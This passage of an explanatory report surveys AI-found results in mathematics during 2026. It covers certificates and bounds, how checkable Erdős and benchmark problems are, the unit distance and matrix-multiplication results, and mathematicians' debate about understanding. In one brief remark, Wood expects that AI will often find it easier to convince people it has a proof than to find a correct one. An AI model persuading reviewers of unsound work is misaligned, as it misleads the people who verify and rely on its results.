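The proof again sums f over pairs, this time of sphere centers. In one dimension the "spheres" are segments of length 1. The function that falls linearly from 1 at the origin to 0 at distance 1 has integral 1, and this gives the obvious bound that the density is at most 1.

Cohn and Elkies conjectured that there are functions that would solve the sphere packing problem in dimensions 8 and 24. Maryna Viazovska found the one for dimension 8, and she and four colleagues then found the one for dimension 24. Her function for dimension 8 comes from number theory, and she had to prove that it met the conditions.

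In other dimensions, even the best function may not be good enough to prove that a packing is optimal. The problem of finding that function has its own dual, and according to *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound on the Sphere Packing* (2026), the two have the same optimal value. A solution of the dual therefore limits what any function can prove. *A dual linear programming bound for sphere packing in dimension 36* (Jumagulov, 2026) gives such a solution, using exact fractions and interval arithmetic. It shows that every Cohn-Elkies bound in dimension 36 is at least 32.91 times the density of the best known packing, so this method can't prove that packing optimal even if it is.

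In August 2026 an OpenAI model found that the best Cohn-Elkies bound shrinks roughly like 2 to the power −0.6044d as the dimension d grows. The previous exponent for sphere packing, 0.5991, dated from 1978. Ignoring slower-growing factors, the change makes the bound about 40 times lower in 1,000 dimensions. The model also proved that no Cohn-Elkies function can improve the new exponent. The theorem is verified by a formal proof in Lean, because a checker that tests one function in one dimension could not verify it. OpenAI said that finding this and nine other results cost about $2,000 in total. *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π* (Salmon, 2026) has since proved an analogous result for codes, using a principle similar to one in OpenAI's proof.

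### What a solver's answer proves

AI has also lowered the bounds in particular dimensions. Cohn, de Laat and Salmon (2022), in *Three-point bounds for sphere packing*, had improved them by considering triples of spheres as well as pairs. Their method requires a large semidefinite program, which people can set up in many ways. Tutunov, Maraval and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based and Sample-Efficient AI-Assisted Math Discovery in Sphere Packing*, used AI to choose the setup. Solving one program can take days, so they couldn't test thousands of candidates as AlphaEvolve does. Their system instead used the results so far to predict which setup to try next. It lowered the bounds in twelve dimensions, including these:

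| Dimension | Old upper bound on density | New upper bound | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63610733 | 0.63610277 | 0.0007% |
| 12 | 0.07971177 | 0.0797066 | 0.006% |
| 16 | 0.02499441 | 0.02492121 | 0.3% |

The new figures come from a high-precision solver, and Tutunov and colleagues describe no separate check in exact arithmetic. As a test, they ran the system in dimension 8, where the answer is known. Its bound of 0.2536695134 is just above the true density of 0.2536695079, as an upper bound should be. But the same comparison lists an older upper bound as 0.2536670, which is below the true density and so is probably a misprint.

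Bockhaus and Glazyrin carried out an exact check for packings of balls of different sizes. A large ball can touch any number of tiny ones, so they asked how many others a ball can touch on average.

They assign two weights to each contact, one for each ball, depending on the ratio of the balls' sizes. The two weights always add up to at least 2. If the weights around any one ball never exceed a total of M, then N balls have a total weight of at most NM, which is at least twice the number of contacts. The average is therefore at most M. A semidefinite program finds a certificate for M:

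| Dimension | Lower bound | Old upper bound | New upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.612 | 13.606 | 13.327 |
| 8 | 240 | 408.386 | 240 |
| 11 | 438 | 1,736 | 916.228 |
| 24 | 196,560 | 393,120 | 196,560 |

The solver's raw output may break some conditions slightly. In most dimensions, Bockhaus and Glazyrin required the solver to satisfy the conditions with a small margin, then rounded the numbers to exact fractions. A margin was impossible in dimensions 8 and 24 because some conditions had to hold with equality, so they worked out the equalities first and imposed them during rounding. To check the final polynomials, they divided the region into small boxes and rewrote each polynomial so that its largest coefficient was an upper limit on its value throughout the box. They used a separate argument for boxes in which the polynomial reached zero.

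Bockhaus and Glazyrin say the main ideas were their own but call AI assistance "indispensable" for the programming and the search for suitable numbers. Claude also helped write the verification code. INFORMS's *What GenAI Taught Us About the Future of Global Optimization* (2026), by two employees of the solver company FICO, warns that outsiders can check an AI-found solution but can hardly verify a bound from AI-written code without examining the code. Publishing a certificate avoids this problem. Bockhaus and Glazyrin's exact polynomials are available as files, so anyone can write an independent checker.

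### The diagonal Ramsey bound

An upper bound on R(k, k) is a claim about all large graphs, but mathematicians can now prove one by finding functions that meet the conditions of a theorem. They have known since 1935 that R(k, k) is less than 4ᵏ. In 2023 Marcelo Campos and three colleagues were the first to replace the 4 with a smaller number, and in 2024 Parth Gupta and three colleagues lowered it to 3.7992, ignoring slower-growing factors. Their theorem uses a function F and two helper functions, M and Y. If these satisfy three conditions for every λ between 0 and 1, e raised to the power F(1) can replace the 4.

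Wang and colleagues included this problem in HorizonMath, and GPT-5.4 Pro submitted functions that give a base of about 3.6961. The model added the term −0.0778λ⁵ to a polynomial from the 2024 paper, so the coefficients add up to −0.2148 and the base is 4 × e^(−0.2148/e). It also supplied constant values of M and Y on each of 200 intervals. The checker tested the conditions across every interval, and Wang and colleagues say experts verified the result.

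However, the check they describe appears to have a gap. One condition requires R(k, l) to be at most about (1/X)ᵏ(1/Y)ˡ for all k and l, where X is calculated from F and M. The checker tests this only for l ≤ k, and it accepts a pair if either (X, Y) or (Y, X) passes. It should require both, because swapping X and Y covers the cases where l is larger than k.

The difference matters for this submission, whose functions give X ≈ 0.23 and Y = 0.9988 near λ = 1. For l = 600k, the condition would limit R(k, l) to about 9ᵏ, but a standard argument with random graphs shows that R(k, l) is at least about 11ᵏ. The base of 3.6961 may still be correct, but this calculation doesn't seem to prove it. Unless someone repairs the step, 3.7992 is the safer figure.

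### Proofs that no object exists

When a SAT solver finds a way to satisfy all the given conditions, that solution is a witness. If no solution exists, many solvers can write a proof that a simpler program can check line by line.

For example, nobody can divide Ann, Bob and Cara between a red team and a blue team so that no two are on the same team. Ann and Bob can't both be blue, so Ann or Bob is red. Bob and Cara can't both be red, so Bob or Cara is blue. Bob can't be both colors, so Ann is red or Cara is blue. Ann and Cara can't both be blue, so in either case Ann is red. The same argument with the colors swapped proves that Ann is blue, which is a contradiction.

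Proofs of non-existence can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied ways to color the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same color. A valid coloring exists for n = 7,824, and it fits in 978 bytes. None exists for n = 7,825, and the proof of this took up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times the size of the coloring. Their program ran for about two days on 800 processor cores. They published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof.

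A proof that uses other kinds of steps may be much shorter. If each of n + 1 pigeons needs its own hole, n holes aren't enough. Counting proves this in one line, but in 1985 Armin Haken showed that the shortest proof grows exponentially with n if it can use only the kind of step in the team example.

A better format is unlikely to solve this problem in general. The question of whether a valid coloring exists is in NP, because a coloring is a short certificate for "yes" that a program can check in polynomial time. The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which "no" has such a certificate. If NP and co-NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, some questions in NP are not in co-NP, so some true claims of non-existence have no short certificate in any format.

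## How much of research mathematics has this form?

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 11 and 17. A single even number that isn't such a sum would refute it, and anyone could check that number by trying the possible pairs. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. No example can settle this conjecture, because one more pair doesn't prove that there are infinitely many, and a refutation would have to show that there are none beyond some point.

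The difference comes from how the claim combines "there is" and "for every":

| Form of the claim | Example | A finite example can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| There is an object such that ... | Some covering system has only odd divisors | If it is true |
| Every object is such that ... | Goldbach's conjecture | If it is false |
| For every number N, there is something larger than N such that ... | The twin prime conjecture | Never |

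The first example is a question Erdős asked about covering systems. A *covering system* is a finite list of different divisors, each with a remainder, such that every whole number leaves the listed remainder when divided by at least one of them. For instance, every whole number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2, 0 when divided by 3, 1 when divided by 4, 5 when divided by 6 or 7 when divided by 12. The pattern repeats every 12 numbers, so checking 0 to 11 is enough. Erdős asked whether all the divisors can be odd and greater than 1. An example can settle this question only if the answer is yes.

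A small change to a question can determine whether a single example could settle it. Erdős also asked whether only finitely many powers of 2 contain just the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3. Three that do are 1, 4 and 256, which is 100111 in base 3. Another example wouldn't show that there are infinitely many, but it would refute the stronger claim that 256 is the last.

A single problem can also contain claims of different forms. The Hadwiger-Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists 5, 6 and 7 as the possible answers. Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős proved that if the plane needs more than a given number of colors, so does some finite set of points. A finite set that needs seven colors would settle the problem, and one that needs six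 would rule out 5. But if the answer is 5, someone has to prove that five colors are enough for the whole plane.

### The labels on Erdős's problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website Erdős Problems, which labels each unresolved problem by what could settle it. This makes it one of the few places where anyone can count problems by logical form. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, gives the figures for October 17, 2026:

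| Label | Problems | What could settle the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 7 | A finite example, if the claim is true |
| Falsifiable | 25 | A finite example, if the claim is false |
| Decidable | 8 | A finite computation, either way |
| Not provable, not disprovable, or neither | 12 | The usual axioms of mathematics rule out a proof, a disproof or both |
| Open | 593 | No finite computation |
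| Total | 645 | |

The first three labels cover 40 problems, or 6.2%. The website describes problems labeled "open" as ones that "cannot be resolved with a finite computation". Some of them don't have a yes-or-no answer. For example, one is to estimate how large a certain sum can be, and another is to find a necessary and sufficient condition on a sequence of whole numbers.

The eight decidable problems may be no easier in practice. The discussion thread *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026) gives the example of problem 580, which would need a "galactic" computation. This typically happens when someone has proved a claim for all sufficiently large numbers. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. By 2002 mathematicians knew this held above roughly 10¹³⁴⁶, which still left far too many numbers to test. Harald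 Helfgott finished the proof in 2013 by lowering the limit to 10²⁷, and a computer had already checked the numbers below that.

A falsifiable conjecture can involve the same difficulty. A *Hadamard matrix* is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. A team of three people and Claude reported one with 668 rows in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026), a collection of open problems with checkable answers. A program can verify it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. But a counterexample to the conjecture would be a size with no such matrix, and confirming it would mean ruling out every possible table of that size.

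The counts are also somewhat out of date. Willems notes that the database recorded only one newly resolved problem in the 38 days before October 17. But OpenAI had released more than 700 proofs on October 6. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, tracks 68 conjectures that Bloom picked in August as especially interesting and difficult. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them.

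### Why 6.2% may be too low

Bloom calls a problem's label "only ever a summary (sometimes somewhat arbitrary)" of what is known about it. Sorting his 68 conjectures by logical form gives a much higher share, 16 of the 68, or 23.5%. A finite example could refute 13 of them if they are false and prove another three if they are true. One of the 13 is the Erdős-Straus conjecture, that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

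Thirteen is just over half of 25, the number of problems labeled falsifiable in the whole database. Either the conjectures that Bloom finds most interesting have this form unusually often, or some problems of this form are not labeled falsifiable. The benchmark also includes only precise statements that an AI system can prove or disprove, so it leaves out requests for an estimate or a condition.

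The labels also ignore partial progress. One of Erdős's oldest questions, from 1931, is about sets of positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the largest number in the second set is smaller. A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set with this property is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

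The set {3, 5, 6, 7} proves that this fraction can't be more than 7/16, or about 0.44. It also gives the same bound for larger sets, because doubling every number and adding the number 1 produces another valid set:

{1, 6, 10, 12, 14}

Sums that include the 1 are odd and the others are even, so no two can be equal. The largest number and the number of subsets have both doubled, so the fraction is still 14/32 = 7/16. A checker can therefore confirm an improved bound from a single finite set. Before 2026 the best known bound was 0.22002.

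But no single set could refute the conjecture, because every set gives a fraction above zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuted it by proving that the fraction can be as close to zero as desired. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the proof does not show how large a set must be to reach a given fraction. Checking one set can therefore verify progress on the problem, but not its solution.

The same is true of the unit distance conjecture, which is about how fast the number of pairs exactly 1 apart can grow with n, for n points in the plane. Refuting it took an infinite family of arrangements and a proof about all of them, although Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the disproof, which OpenAI announced in May, a counterexample.

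Nobody has counted how many of the 593 "open" problems allow progress of this kind. The number is probably much larger than 40, since questions about growth rates and extreme sizes are common on the website.

### Why it may be too high

A conjecture that an example could refute may be true, and then there is no example to find. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the zeros of a function closely connected to prime numbers, is the most famous case. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that it is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when every positive whole number n satisfies

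σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln Hₙ

The divisors of 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side for n = 12 is about 28.32, so the inequality holds by a small margin. A single number for which the inequality failed would refute the hypothesis.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had produced the proof with Claude, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it the next day. Their statement, reprinted in ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), says they used two independent tools to compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. They then ran several proof checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect the checkers. People could therefore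 supervise this result too, but by checking a formal proof.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Bloom's 68 conjectures. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them in the official benchmark run, which allowed one attempt and $300 per conjecture, and three more in further attempts. Each solution was a Lean proof, and none of the five came down to a finite example:

| Problem | Result | Why no finite example settled it |
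|---|---|---|
| 1, different subset sums | Disproved | Needs sets with fractions as close to zero as desired |
| 74, graphs that are almost two-colorable | Disproved | Needs a theorem about all graphs of a certain kind |
| 126, prime factors of sums | Proved | Concerns a growth rate |
| 548, trees inside graphs | Proved | An example could have refuted it, but it is true |
| 571, growth rates for graphs without a given subgraph | Proved | Covers infinitely many rates |

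The same uncertainty affects problems that people have chosen because their answers can be checked. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10–40% of the problems in Epoch AI's collection have no solution of the required kind. In September 2026 Epoch AI removed a problem about the *stretched Littlewood-Richardson coefficients*, a family of numbers from algebra, because its staff were no longer confident that any counterexample was small enough to check.

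### What HorizonMath can and can't measure

HorizonMath, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues introduced in March 2026 and have since revised, has 113 problems in three classes. In the largest class, the answer is an exact formula, as with the physics integral. Problems in the second class require constructions that beat a published record, and those in the third require objects that nobody has found before.

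One construction problem asks for seven lists of six increasing whole numbers, each starting with 0. No difference between two numbers in the same list may occur more than once across the seven lists. The goal is to make the largest number as small as possible. In the best published solution it is 112, so an answer has to bring it down to 111 or less. Each list has 15 differences, which makes 105 in total. Because they are all different positive whole numbers, the largest is at least 105, which leaves only 105 to 111 as possible improvements.

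One problem in the third class is to find three Latin squares of order 10 that are all orthogonal to one another. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10-by-10 table with every digit once in each row and column. Two of them are *orthogonal* if placing one on top of the other produces all 100 ordered pairs of digits. A program can check a proposed answer by comparing just three pairs of tables. The problem is also decidable in principle, since there are finitely many such tables, but nobody has found three or proved that they don't exist.

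Wang and colleagues included ten problems with known solutions for comparison, and the other 103 were unsolved. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved 13 problems, including six of the unsolved ones. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved three of those six. These scores exclude the many answers that had the right digits but broke the benchmark's rules.

Four of the six new results are formulas: the physics integral, a number connected with the Airy function, and two quantities from electromagnetism. Matching digits alone doesn't prove any of these formulas. The other two results improve bounds. One is an arrangement of 128 thin triangles that covers less area, and the other is the diagonal Ramsey bound, whose check appears to have a gap. None of the six solves a problem from the third class.

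These scores measure how well models do on checkable problems. They can't be used to estimate how common such problems are, because Wang and colleagues included no other kind in the benchmark. To estimate the share, someone would have to choose open problems without regard to their form and then count how many are checkable. The Erdős database comes closer to this, because Bloom collects problems that Erdős posed or popularized, whether or not they are checkable.

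*Optimization Constants in Mathematics* (2026), a public repository started by Damek Davis, Paata Ivanisvili and Terence Tao, has the same limitation. It records the best known upper and lower bounds on constants that mathematicians are actively studying, such as the autocorrelation constant. Wang and colleagues counted 96 problems in it. That is plenty of work for systems like AlphaEvolve, but the repository leaves out questions that aren't about constants.

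### Which fields have checkable problems?

HorizonMath draws on number theory, combinatorics, discrete geometry, coding theory, special functions, spectral theory, statistical mechanics and continuum physics. Most of Erdős's problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory. Quanta Magazine reports that these three areas have been more accessible to language models than other areas. This is another reason the Erdős problems are favorable to AI.

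ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) provides a rough comparison. Language models ranked its 500 problems by importance, so it isn't a survey of mathematicians, but nobody had to be able to check an answer by computer for a problem to qualify. Its largest subjects are these:

| Subject | Problems out of 500 | Closest fields in HorizonMath |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory and arithmetic geometry | 117 | Number theory |
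| Geometry and topology | 73 | None |
| Theoretical computer science | 57 | None |
| Algebra, representation theory and category theory | 49 | None |
| Analysis and partial differential equations | 38 | Special functions, spectral theory |
| Probability, ergodic theory and dynamics | 37 | Statistical mechanics, in part |
| Combinatorics and discrete geometry | 34 | Combinatorics, discrete geometry |

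Combinatorics and discrete geometry, the source of many of AlphaEvolve's records, make up about 7% of this list. Geometry, topology and algebra make up almost a quarter, but HorizonMath's only category in these fields is discrete geometry.

Some of these fields do have checkable problems. Epoch AI's collection includes one from algebraic geometry, which is to find curves with many rational points. Another is to find a polynomial whose roots have exactly the symmetries of the Mathieu group M₂₃, a group with about ten million elements. People working with AI solved the M₂₃ problem in August 2026.

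A problem about knots worked less well. The task was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by letting the string pass through itself once. The algorithm has to work for every knot, but a program can test it only on particular ones. Epoch AI removed the problem in July because its checker couldn't recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

Erdős's problems come mostly from fields in which the objects are finite and easy to write down. If a finite example or computation could fully settle roughly 6.2% of them, the share is probably lower in topology or category theory, although nobody has labeled those fields' open problems in the same way. Adamczewski and Bloom give no number, but they similarly write that the "vast majority" of open problems need a proof of a general statement.

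## What important mathematics falls outside this form?

In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted one of Erdős's favorite conjectures with a construction that no program can test. The *unit distance problem*, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, the best known arrangement had been a square grid.

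A grid contains many equal distances. For example, 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways:

33² + 4² = 32² + 9² = 31² + 12² = 24² + 23² = 1,105

Each way gives eight steps of length √1105 from one grid point to another, because the two numbers can swap places and either can be negative. If we shrink a large grid so that this length becomes 1, every point far from the edge has 32 neighbors at distance 1. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give more neighbors but need larger grids. In the best grids, the number of neighbors grows without limit, but more slowly than n^0.1, n^0.01 or any other fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points can make the average number of neighbors grow as fast as such a power.

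No finite set of points can refute this, because a set with surprisingly many pairs might be an exception. A refutation needs an infinite family of sets and a proof that, for some fixed ε > 0, every set of n points in the family has at least n^(1+ε) pairs. OpenAI announced that its model had found such a family and that outside mathematicians had checked the proof.

### Shadows of high-dimensional shapes

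The construction starts in a space with many dimensions, and a simple version uses a cube. If you draw three arrows of length 1 in different directions on a sheet of paper, and mark the eight points you can reach from a starting point by following any selection of them, you get a picture of a wire cube whose 12 edges all have length 1. With k arrows there are 2ᵏ points, each joined by edges to k neighbors. This isn't enough to refute the conjecture, because doubling the number of points adds only one neighbor to each.

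The number of neighbors has to grow exponentially too. Suppose a set made in dimension d has n points, where n is at most Aᵈ, and the points have at least Bᵈ neighbors on average, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. Then the average number of neighbors is at least n to the power log B / log A, a fixed power of n.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the model's proof. The proof uses *number fields*, systems of numbers that extend the fractions with roots of polynomials. In the fields the model chose, each number corresponds to a list of complex numbers. Keeping one entry from each list turns the numbers into points in the plane. If one entry in a list has size 1, all of them do, and each such number gives an arrow of length 1. Erdős's grid comes from the simplest of these fields. The model used an infinite sequence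 of fields with longer and longer lists.

A program can check a small part of the proof. The simplified version starts with the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, together with 101. It requires −1, 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 to be remainders of squares after division by 101:

| Square | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 10² = 100 | 100, which is the same as −1 |
| 45² = 2,025 | 5 |
| 35² = 1,225 | 13 |
| 44² = 1,936 | 17 |
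| 18² = 324 | 21 |
| 29² = 841 | 33 |

It also requires that 6 is at most 25/4, where the two sides come from counting relations and generators of a group of symmetries. A theorem from the 1960s by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich then guarantees that the sequence of fields never ends. The seven primes are in principle a finite witness, but almost everything a reader has to verify is in the reduction theorem, which draws on decades of number theory.

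Looking at the point sets would not help, because in the simplified proof ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ and the number of points in even the smallest set has more than six quintillion digits. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised the exponent to 1.014, compared with an upper bound of 4/3. The grid's exponent is roughly 1 + 0.69/ln(ln n), so even Sawin's bound beats the grid only once n has around 10²¹ digits.

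So experts had to read the argument. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians behind the simplified version, to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he was soon convinced. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks checking went fairly smoothly because the simplified argument takes only a few pages. People might have been less willing to spend time on a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood warns that this success does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. She expects that convincing people it has a proof will often be easier for AI than finding a correct one.

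### Counterexamples that still need a proof

Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, wrote in August that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved had fallen to counterexamples. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who also worked on the simplified proof, names four, but a short program can fully check only one of them:

| Counterexample | What someone has to verify |
|---|---|
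| The Jacobian map | A calculation with polynomials |
| Point sets with many unit distances | A growth rate across infinitely many sets |
| A group that is not *sofic* | That permutations of finite sets cannot approximate an infinite group |
| Colorings without a single-colored triangle | That their size grows faster than exponentially with the number of colors |

Gowers also points out that "counterexample" is hard to define. One way to state Vinogradov's theorem is that there is a number N beyond which every odd number is a sum of three primes. N is a finite object, but a program cannot test it by trying every larger odd number. Nobody calls N an example, because the difficult part is proving the claim about all those numbers.

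### The exponent of matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve's recipe for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications also gives a bound for matrices of every size, because it works recursively. The work increases 48-fold each time the side length grows by a factor of 4. It therefore grows like n to the power log 48 / log 4. Any recipe of this kind turns into an exponent:

| Recipe | Multiplications | Exponent |
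|---|---|---|
| 2-by-2, usual method | 8 | 3 |
| 2-by-2, Strassen | 7 | 2.807 |
| 4-by-4, AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2.792 |

The *exponent of matrix multiplication* is the lowest value that c can approach when a method multiplies two n × n matrices in about nᶜ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain that it is at least 2 because the product has n² entries and a method has to write down all of them. By 2024, much more complicated methods had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371, and many researchers hoped to reach 2.

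In 2026 OpenAI's models proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that OpenAI published methods in October whose exponents come as close to 9/4 as desired, and on November 24 a proof that no method can go below it. For matrices with a million rows and columns, n³ is 10¹⁸, n^2.371 is about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ and n^2.25 is about 3.2 × 10¹³. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be so large that a method with a lower exponent is slower in practice, and the result does not speed up any real computation.

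A single algorithm can prove an upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication, and a program can check that algorithm by comparing coefficients. A lower bound must hold for every algorithm, including those that nobody has thought of. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the November paper proves that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, five times the number of entries in the answer.

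The proof is by contradiction and begins with a task that seems unrelated to matrices, checking that none of several lists contains the same item twice. A network of comparisons can do this by sorting each list and comparing neighboring items. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could compress many such networks into a single network smaller than an earlier theorem allows. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was less surprised by the number 9/4 than by the fact that anyone could prove an exponent above 2 at all.

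The Lean proof covers only methods without division, while the paper also allows division. This does not affect the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from such methods with little extra computation.

Kasanmascheff also reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2. Sun and OpenAI can't both be right, and a finite object could show that OpenAI is wrong. If the exponent were below 9/4, then for some size m there would be a recipe with fewer than m^(9/4) multiplications, such as fewer than 512 for 16-by-16 matrices. Anyone could check that recipe the way they can check AlphaEvolve's. Until someone produces one, the Lean-checked proof is much stronger evidence than Sun's claim.

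### Definitions, theories and explanations

Specialists may care more about general theorems than about the best-known counterexamples. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that he hadn't heard of the Jacobian conjecture until AI disproved it. But he writes of OpenAI's ten results from August, "I feel their importance in my bones." Those results include new lower bounds on circuit size and a proof that a lattice problem is hard to solve even approximately, which are claims about every circuit and every fast program.

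Some important mathematical work, such as choosing a definition, makes no true-or-false claim for a calculation to check. For example, mathematicians do not count 1 as a prime number, so that every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorization into primes. If 1 were prime, 6 would be 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. Mathematicians prefer this definition because it makes their theorems simpler, but they may need years of work with a new definition before they can judge it.

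The same is true of theories. Litt writes that many people in his own fields, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on "programs, rather than problems". The well-known open questions in these fields usually need new theory, and in May he thought AI had had minimal impact. In October, the mathematician Vamsi Pritham Pingali told The Indian Express (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*) that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes". If he is right, the lack of a simple checker has not kept AI out of these areas.

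Explanations of why a result is true also fall outside this form. Checking eight delivery plans proves that Rybin's network refutes Goemans's conjecture, but does not explain why. Ge and colleagues explain why by comparing how much each kind of plan can send along free routes. Both arguments are valid, so a proof checker would accept either one, whether or not it explains the result.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

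On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, issued a declaration objecting to how AI companies were using famous problems. It appeared three days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, and grew out of a week of discussions, according to Tao (2026) in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Its main argument, quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

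Solving famous problems is a useful proxy for mathematical progress as long as the solutions also bring new understanding. In the text translated in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, the medallists write that solving a famous problem used to be a clear sign of new methods and points of view. Other mathematicians then studied these for years in lectures and conversations. If an AI system solves such a problem in days, the answer can arrive before anyone has learned anything. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false statements "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

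This objection applies to formal proofs as well as to witnesses. A 17-million-line Lean proof can establish a theorem beyond reasonable doubt without anyone understanding it.

*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) adds a practical argument against supplying answers without reasons. People cannot work out what they need to know if they lack the relevant understanding. The work on AlphaEvolve offers some support, since people often got better results after changing the question or the score, which they could do only because they understood the problem.

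Other mathematicians disagree with at least part of the declaration. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that there is a crisis but disputes that understanding is the only proper goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do that, while others mainly want to understand and value problems as a way to get there. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds. He has had early access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him.

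In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as understanding changes over time. He noted that the classification of finite simple groups already takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and that it may likewise take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces. His employer builds such systems, but his example is fair. Many people share the medallists' concern, as the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Whether problems exist for the sake of understanding is a question of values, which neither signatures nor experiments can settle.

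### What people have learned from the objects

The Jacobian counterexample is a good test of whether people learn anything from AI's answers. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg thinks it teaches almost nothing. That is a reasonable view of the formula alone, because a reader can check every step and still have no idea why the map works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao looked for the reason it works.

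A cubic equation explains a great deal. Suppose the map sends (x, y, z) to (a, b, c), and x is not 0. Then r = y + 1/x is a root of

cr³ − 2r² + br − 2a = 0

A reader can confirm this by substituting the three formulas for a, b and c. The output determines the equation but not which of its roots r is. For example, the output (−1, −1, 1) gives r³ − 2r² − r + 2 = 0, whose roots are −1, 1 and 2. Each root belongs to a different starting point, and the map sends all three points to (−1, −1, 1):

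| Root | Starting point |
|---|---|
| −1 | (1/3, −4, 27) |
| 1 | (−1, 2, 9) |
| 2 | (2/3, 1/2, −9/8) |

The formulas also ensure that r is never a repeated root. A small change to a cubic's coefficients moves an unrepeated root only slightly, so near any starting point the output determines the root and therefore the point. The map is therefore reversible near every point, but it is not reversible overall because a cubic can have three different roots. Points with x = 0 fit the same pattern if we count a missing root as a root at infinity.

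The determinant is therefore never zero, even when x, y and z are complex numbers. A polynomial that is never zero over the complex numbers must be constant, which is why 1,329 coefficients vanish. This looks like a coincidence to anyone who only multiplies out the determinant.

None of this was necessary to refute the conjecture, but it lets a reader produce as many triples of colliding points as they like and replaces a long calculation with an idea that might work elsewhere. Blumberg's view applies better to the formula alone than to what people can learn by studying it.

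An AI's construction of Nikodym sets led to a new theorem. In such a set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the goal is to use as few points as possible. On the nine-point grid, removing the cap set (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) leaves a Nikodym set of five points. The removed point (0, 0), for instance, lies on a line with (1, 2) and (2, 1), which are both in the set.

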